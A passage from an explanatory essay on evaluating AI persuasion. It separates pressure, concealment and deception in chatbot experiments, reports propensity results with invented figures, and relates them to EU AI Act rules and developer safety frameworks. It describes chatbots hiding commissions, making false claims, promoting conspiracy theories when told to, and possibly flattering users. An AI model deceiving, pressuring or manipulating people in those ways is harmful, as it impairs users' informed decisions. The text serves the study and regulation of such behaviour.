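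In everyday conversations, the 0.58 correlation could reflect how sellers behave, because pushy sellers may lie more. The experiment rules this out by assigning pressure and false claims independently. If the manipulation checks succeeded, the two should be almost unrelated in the transcripts, so most of the correlation must come from the judge.

Separate groups of people should rate each property, as in Dillard, Wilson and colleagues' study of politeness. Raters of covertness need to see the card as well as the transcript, and raters of deceptiveness need the accurate fact sheet. Human ratings can also be wrong, but they are a useful check because AI judges may share the same blind spots. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard for this reason, although it also has a panel of three AI judges.

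### Simulated participants, other subjects and other countries

Language models that play participants are useful for testing prompts and finding mistakes before recruiting people, but they can't replace people for measuring how persuasive a chatbot is. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), human persuaders won over real people in 34% of games. The researchers calculated that the same conversations would have won over a perfectly rational simulated target in only 2%. That target was a simple program, not a language model, but the gap shows that a plausible stand-in can respond very differently from the people it represents.

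Premiums measured in one country or on one subject may not apply elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the US differed significantly from each other in 5 of 14. Testing a product for all three countries would require at least one Indian sample and one British or American sample, each large enough to produce its own estimates.

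The AI judge also needs new checks for each subject. Akbulut and colleagues validated theirs only on policy conversations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges agree fairly well on visible features, such as whether a reply is a refusal, but much less on features that require interpretation. Pressure and misleading omissions probably require interpretation.

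### Letting the model choose its own methods

The factorial experiment assigns the methods, so it can't show which ones a model would choose. That requires a separate propensity run. The model receives the accurate fact sheet, including the fund's losses and the commission, and the goal of getting the user to choose the Harbour Fund. Its instructions don't mention pressure, disclosure or lying. In a comparison version, the model receives the same facts, but its goal is to help the user decide.

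The researchers then record how often the model applies pressure, leaves out the commission, denies it when asked, and makes a false or misleading claim. Akbulut and colleagues' milder prompt was similar, but it told the model not to deceive, so it couldn't measure how often the model would deceive with no instruction either way. Only the propensity run measures covertness as the model's own behaviour, because in the main experiment the card on the screen determines what people know.

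Four hundred conversations are enough for this run. With that many, a rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about three percentage points either way. Most of the conversations can use simulated users, but some should be with real people, because simulated users can bring out more manipulation than real people do. The users should include some who refuse and some who ask about the chatbot's motives, because a model may behave well until a user resists.

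Propensity can be low even when efficacy is high. Model B gains 8 points when someone supplies it with false claims, but it might make such claims in only 2% of conversations when nobody does. Refusals are also informative. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63%, and declined in 16%.

### Three objections

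Nobody can fully separate these properties in natural speech. Wording that is too firm for the evidence, for example, both pressures people and misleads them. Pressure may also be hard to combine with covertness, since Muir and colleagues' participants expected threats to be the easiest technique to see through. Some tactics, such as an invented deadline, inherently belong to two properties and need their own test condition.

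For other tactics, researchers can use the manipulation checks to estimate roughly how much the overlap matters. If the deceptive chatbot made one more claim than the accurate one, Hackenburg and colleagues' (2025) figure of 0.3 points per claim suggests the extra claim would explain about 0.3 points of an 8-point deception premium.

The side effect in the invented checks is larger. Hiding the aim reduced the share of people who could name it by 56 percentage points and added 8 points of persuasion for Model A. Pressure raised that share by 8 percentage points, which at the same rate would reduce Model A's persuasion by about 8 × 8/56 = 1.1 points. Without this side effect, pressure would add about 2 points for Model A instead of 1. A researcher studying how pressure works may want the corrected figure, but a company deciding whether its app should send pushy messages needs the original one,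 because the app's users would notice the aim too.

Some combinations may be unrealistic. A fraudster who lies about a fund, for example, is unlikely to announce the commission first. But a chatbot with a proper commission notice can still pass on false information from a fund manager, and testing that case shows whether disclosure still protects people when the claims are false.

The objection is stronger against the average across all eight conditions, which gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. If almost every real conversation were gentle and accurate with a hidden aim, the relevant effects would be 13 points for Model A and 8 for Model B, and the models would no longer look equal. Researchers who know how often each combination occurs can weight the results by frequency.

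The firmer limit is ethical, because half of the persuaded participants receive false or misleading claims and half don't know the chatbot's aim. An ethics committee should approve the study, and participants should not risk their own money and should be free to leave at any time. The experiment on r/ChangeMyView shows why researchers shouldn't skip consent. But asking for consent can also affect the results. Costello and colleagues' consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. Such a warning probably makes everyone a little more suspicious, so the premiums may be smaller than outside an experiment.

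In this experiment, researchers can't ethically make false claims about a person's real savings, or deliberately mislead people in financial trouble, although these may be the cases that matter most. They also can't measure how long a false belief lasts, because they have to correct it before the participant leaves. Evidence on that will have to come from people whom real chatbots have already misled.

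## Reporting a profile and using it in decisions

A test that varies pressure, concealment and deception separately produces about a dozen numbers, while a persuasion test produces one. The card below is a proposed format for reporting them, with invented figures. It covers the two imaginary models that each raised the Harbour Fund's share of people's money by ten percentage points. Each model talked to 784 people, and a control group had 196. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

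| Part of the card | Entry | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, in points | Average of the eight conditions | 10 (7 to 13) | 10 (7 to 13) |
| | All three properties high | 15 (10 to 20) | 16 (11 to 21) |
| Contribution of each property, in points | Pressure | 1 (−2 to 4) | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| | Concealment premium | 8 (5 to 11) | 2 (−1 to 5) |
| | Deception premium | 1 (−2 to 4) | 8 (5 to 11) |
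| The attempts, low → high version | Replies with pressure | 5% → 60% | 6% → 58% |
| | People who could name the aim | 80% → 24% | 78% → 25% |
| | False or misleading claims | 1% → 32% | 1% → 33% |
| Propensity, when told only to sell the fund | Conversations with pressure | 6% (4 to 9) | 15% (12 to 19) |
| | Conversations that left out the commission | 70% (65 to 74) | 20% (16 to 24) |
| | Conversations with a false or misleading claim | 10% (7 to 13) | 2% (1 to 4) |
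| Conditions tested | | British adults, text chat in English, one invented product, choice made straight after the chat | The same |

The premiums mean little without the rows about the attempts. Model B's deception premium is the effect of raising the share of false or misleading claims from 1% to about a third. A test that raised it to only 4% would probably find a much smaller premium, and someone who saw only the premium might conclude that lying doesn't make the model more persuasive. Readers also need the intervals, because Model A's deception premium of 1 point is compatible with a true value of 4.

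A full card would also name the model version, its instructions and the AI judge that scored the transcripts. It should leave untested domains blank, because King reports that success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another. A result for savings is therefore weak evidence about health or politics.

### Weights can reverse the ranking

Suppose a regulator wants one number and adds the two premiums together, giving concealment a weight of *w* and deception the rest:

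total = w × concealment premium + (1 − w) × deception premium

| Weight on concealment | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.8 | 5.6 | B |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.0 | B |
| 60% | 5.2 | 4.4 | A |

The order flips at a weight of about 54%. Whether the weight should be above or below that depends on how bad a hidden commission is compared with an invented record, which is a question of values that the experiment can't settle. Equal weights are also a value judgment, because they treat a point of persuasion gained by hiding an aim as exactly as bad as one gained by lying.

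A total can also make an uncertain difference look reliable. At a weight of 40%, Model B scores 1.8 points more than Model A, but the confidence interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 4.7. If one model had the lower premium for both concealment and deception, though, it would have the lower total whatever positive weights were used.

### The case for a total

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a card with a dozen entries doesn't determine the answer. Unless the developer sets a threshold in advance, it can point to whichever entry looks best.

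Separate limits would meet some of this need. For example, a company could decide to hold back any sales model that makes false or misleading claims in more than 5% of conversations, whatever its other results. Model A would fail and Model B would pass. With separate limits, the company wouldn't have to weigh lying against concealment, but the outcomes can be arbitrary. A model just under every limit passes, while one that exceeds a single limit fails even if it is excellent on everything else.

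A total is easier to defend when its weights stand for something measurable. For a company that will let the model write its own sales pitch, a natural weight for each premium is how often the model uses that kind of influence:

Model A: 0.70 × 8 + 0.10 × 1 = 5.7 points

Model B: 0.20 × 2 + 0.02 × 8 = 0.6 points

By this measure, Model A is a much greater concern than Model B. But for a fraudster who will supply the false claims, a model's own habits hardly matter, and Model B is more useful because its deception premium is 8 points. Anyone reporting a total should therefore state the use it applies to. This total also assumes that the model's own omissions and falsehoods work as well as those in the experiment, which is doubtful because one false claim in a conversation probably has less effect than four.

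### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Laws and company policies already set different limits on AI influence. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, manipulative and deceptive techniques were added through amendments from the European Parliament. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but it left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged.

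Using such a technique breaks the law only if it meets other conditions, which the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out. The technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) makes clear, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

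The subliminal part of the ban concerns covertness about technique, such as flashing an image too quickly for anyone to notice. The deceptive part concerns deceptiveness, but in a wider sense than a design to mislead. According to the European Commission, false or misleading information can count if it deceives people, even when no human intended it to. Accurate information can also count if its presentation distorts the decision. An incidental hallucination may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

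It is harder to tell which techniques count as "purposefully manipulative". The guidelines include influence that people notice but can't resist, which would cover some forms of pressure. Yet they also describe the "primarily covert nature of the influence" as a key element of the ban. A charity chatbot that tells people it is trying to make them feel guilty could therefore be classified either way, although a small donation would hardly be significant harm. Lawful persuasion means explaining the system's objectives, giving accurate information and leaving people free to decide. The savings chatbot that admitted its commission and the fund's losses fits that description well.

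Efficacy alone is weak evidence of a breach, because honest advice also changes people's decisions. The two premiums are better evidence, because they estimate how much of the change depends on hiding or misleading. A quiz on fees and losses helps show whether the decision was informed. These results could count as evidence even before a product's release, because the European Commission requires only sufficient indication that the distortion is likely, not proof that it has already happened.

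None of them measures significant harm, and many cases would probably not meet that condition. If a chatbot moves an extra ten percentage points of a £5,000 pot into the Harbour Fund, the average user pays £4.50 a year in fees (0.9% of £500). The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant but still require a material and significant effect on individuals. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately set a lower threshold for harm in their experiments, partly because researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers, and partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society, which is the kind of case the ban handles worst.

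EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive commercial practices, which correspond roughly to deceptiveness and pressure, and it has no threshold of significant harm. If the savings app had customers in the EU, an invented record would be easier to pursue under that law than under Article 5.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must design a chatbot so that people learn they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A separate duty to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form had a four-month grace period, ending on 2 December, for systems already on the market.

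The duty depends on one part of covertness, whether the speaker's identity is hidden. The relevant measurement is the share of users who know they are talking to an AI, corrected for people who would say they were talking to an AI regardless of who the speaker was.

The European Commission lists manipulation and fraud among the risks that the transparency duties should reduce. An identity label seems a weak tool for that in a chat window. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that such a label had no meaningful effect, while disclosing the aim and instructions roughly halved persuasion. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't govern chatbots but require adverts to name their sponsor and explain any targeting based on personal data.

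Campaigns are unlikely to volunteer this information. In the same experiment, people who learned the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A deployer could also declare a false aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the declared aim with the system's instructions, then run test conversations to see which option the system favours.

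### Thresholds for the most capable models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. The chapter is concerned with distorted beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions, especially through long conversations and influence that people can't detect. The risk under the code therefore depends mainly on efficacy and reach, and covertness and deceptiveness aggravate it. The most relevant entry on the card is the effect when all three properties are high, alongside an estimate of how many people the model could reach.

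Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. King calls this level exploratory. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Because the concern is misuse, a model's behaviour under hostile instructions matters more than its behaviour in ordinary use.

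Efficacy is hard to apply to this threshold because people may respond to honest arguments as well as manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy for this reason. To isolate the effect of manipulation, testers would need to compare the same model with and without it. In the Akbulut study, explicit instructions to manipulate usually made no significant difference to efficacy.

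By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It chose to handle the risk through usage policies, including limits on political campaigning, and through investigations of misuse. A reasonable argument for this is that harm from persuasion usually builds up over many conversations and depends on who deploys the model, so a test before release may reveal less than monitoring afterwards. But monitoring finds problems only after people have encountered them, and users rarely report influence they haven't noticed. OpenAI has also signed the code of practice, so it is still committed to assessing the risk of manipulation.

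| Rule or framework | What it turns on | Measurement that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Covert, deceptive or irresistible influence that causes significant harm | Both premiums, a quiz on the facts, the size of individual losses |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Covertness about the speaker | Share of users who know it is an AI |
| Code of practice | Efficacy at scale, especially if undetected or deceptive | Effect of the strongest combination, number of people reached |
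| Google DeepMind's threshold | Efficacy under misuse that could lead to severe harm | Effect with manipulation minus effect without it |
| OpenAI's approach from April 2025 | Breaches of its usage rules | Propensity, and audits of real conversations |

### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

Scores for pressure, concealment and deception measure how a model influences people, but not whether it moves them in a sensible direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for that based on deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way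 to change one's mind.

The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as voting reform, energy, taxes and chatbots. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the polls' topics and the rest talked about travel. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners and did not ask them to persuade. The researchers compared the average change in opinion on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

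The conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as deliberation had, for the questions on chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the other political questions (p = 0.02). The travel conversations showed no such relationship. The six models had very similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities.

Opinions also spread further apart after the AI conversations, whereas deliberation had brought them together. On a 0-to-10 scale, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 with AI and fell by 0.13 in the polls. The rise did not differ significantly from that in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues wonder whether the models were telling people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

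DeliberationBench can detect a problem that a profile of the three properties misses. A chatbot could be gentle, accurate and open about its purpose, yet steadily draw people towards positions they would abandon after a fair discussion. It would score low on all three properties, but the opinion shifts it caused would go in the opposite direction from those in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues consider such a divergence especially worrying when it benefits the company that made the model.

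The benchmark has the opposite limitation because it compares only where people's views end up. The benchmark paper calls it procedural because the standard comes from a fair procedure, but a chatbot that produced the same shifts by lying would score well. The paper acknowledges that matching shifts don't imply matching mechanisms. It also warns developers against training models to maximise the score, since a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. Polls also go out of date, and all of these were American. Most everyday decisions, such as which savings fund to choose, have no deliberative poll.

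### Measuring harm and autonomy directly

Another view is that testers should measure outcomes instead of tactics, because people ultimately care about whether the AI leaves them worse off or less able to think for themselves. The best argument for this view is that bad advice can be open, honest and gentle, so testers who measure only tactics would miss it.

Suppose a chatbot that earns no commission tells a user, "I'm an AI, and I'd suggest the five-year account. It pays 4%, and you can't withdraw early." Everything it says is true, but it never asked whether the user had debts. The user puts £5,000 into the account while owing £3,000 on a credit card at 25% interest. Paying off the card with £3,000 of the savings would have saved £750 in card interest over the year and lost £120 in savings interest, so the advice leaves the user about £630 worse off. Pressure, concealment and deception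 are all close to zero, and both premiums would be too. Comparing users' finances a year later could detect the loss.

Akbulut and colleagues separate these concerns into process harm, which comes from undermining someone's reasoning, and outcome harm, which requires a change that is against the person's interests. They use manipulative cues to measure the first and changes in belief or behaviour to measure the second. The second measure is loose because it gives the same score whether the change helps or harms the person. For example, moving money from a risky fund to a steady one could be good for a nervous saver but bad for a young one with decades to invest.

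Measuring harm directly requires a standard for what is good for each person, which is feasible for debt but much less so for politics. It also takes time, and it can overlook bad conduct that leads to a good outcome. For example, a chatbot that invents a scandal to scare someone out of a terrible fund has lied to them, even though it has improved their finances.

Autonomy is harder to measure than money, but the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 offer a starting point. Under these guidelines, people making an informed decision must understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Researchers could ask people to explain the case for the option they rejected, or tell them everything about the persuasion attempt and count how many change their decision. They could also take the chatbot away after some months and test how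 well people decide without it.

That last test would detect a harm that doesn't show up in any single conversation. An excellent adviser that is always honest and never pushy may still leave people out of practice at weighing options, and so more vulnerable to a later adviser that is dishonest and pushy. If the test found that this skill had declined, the developer might have the chatbot ask for the user's own view before giving advice, since a commission notice or a fact-check would not help.
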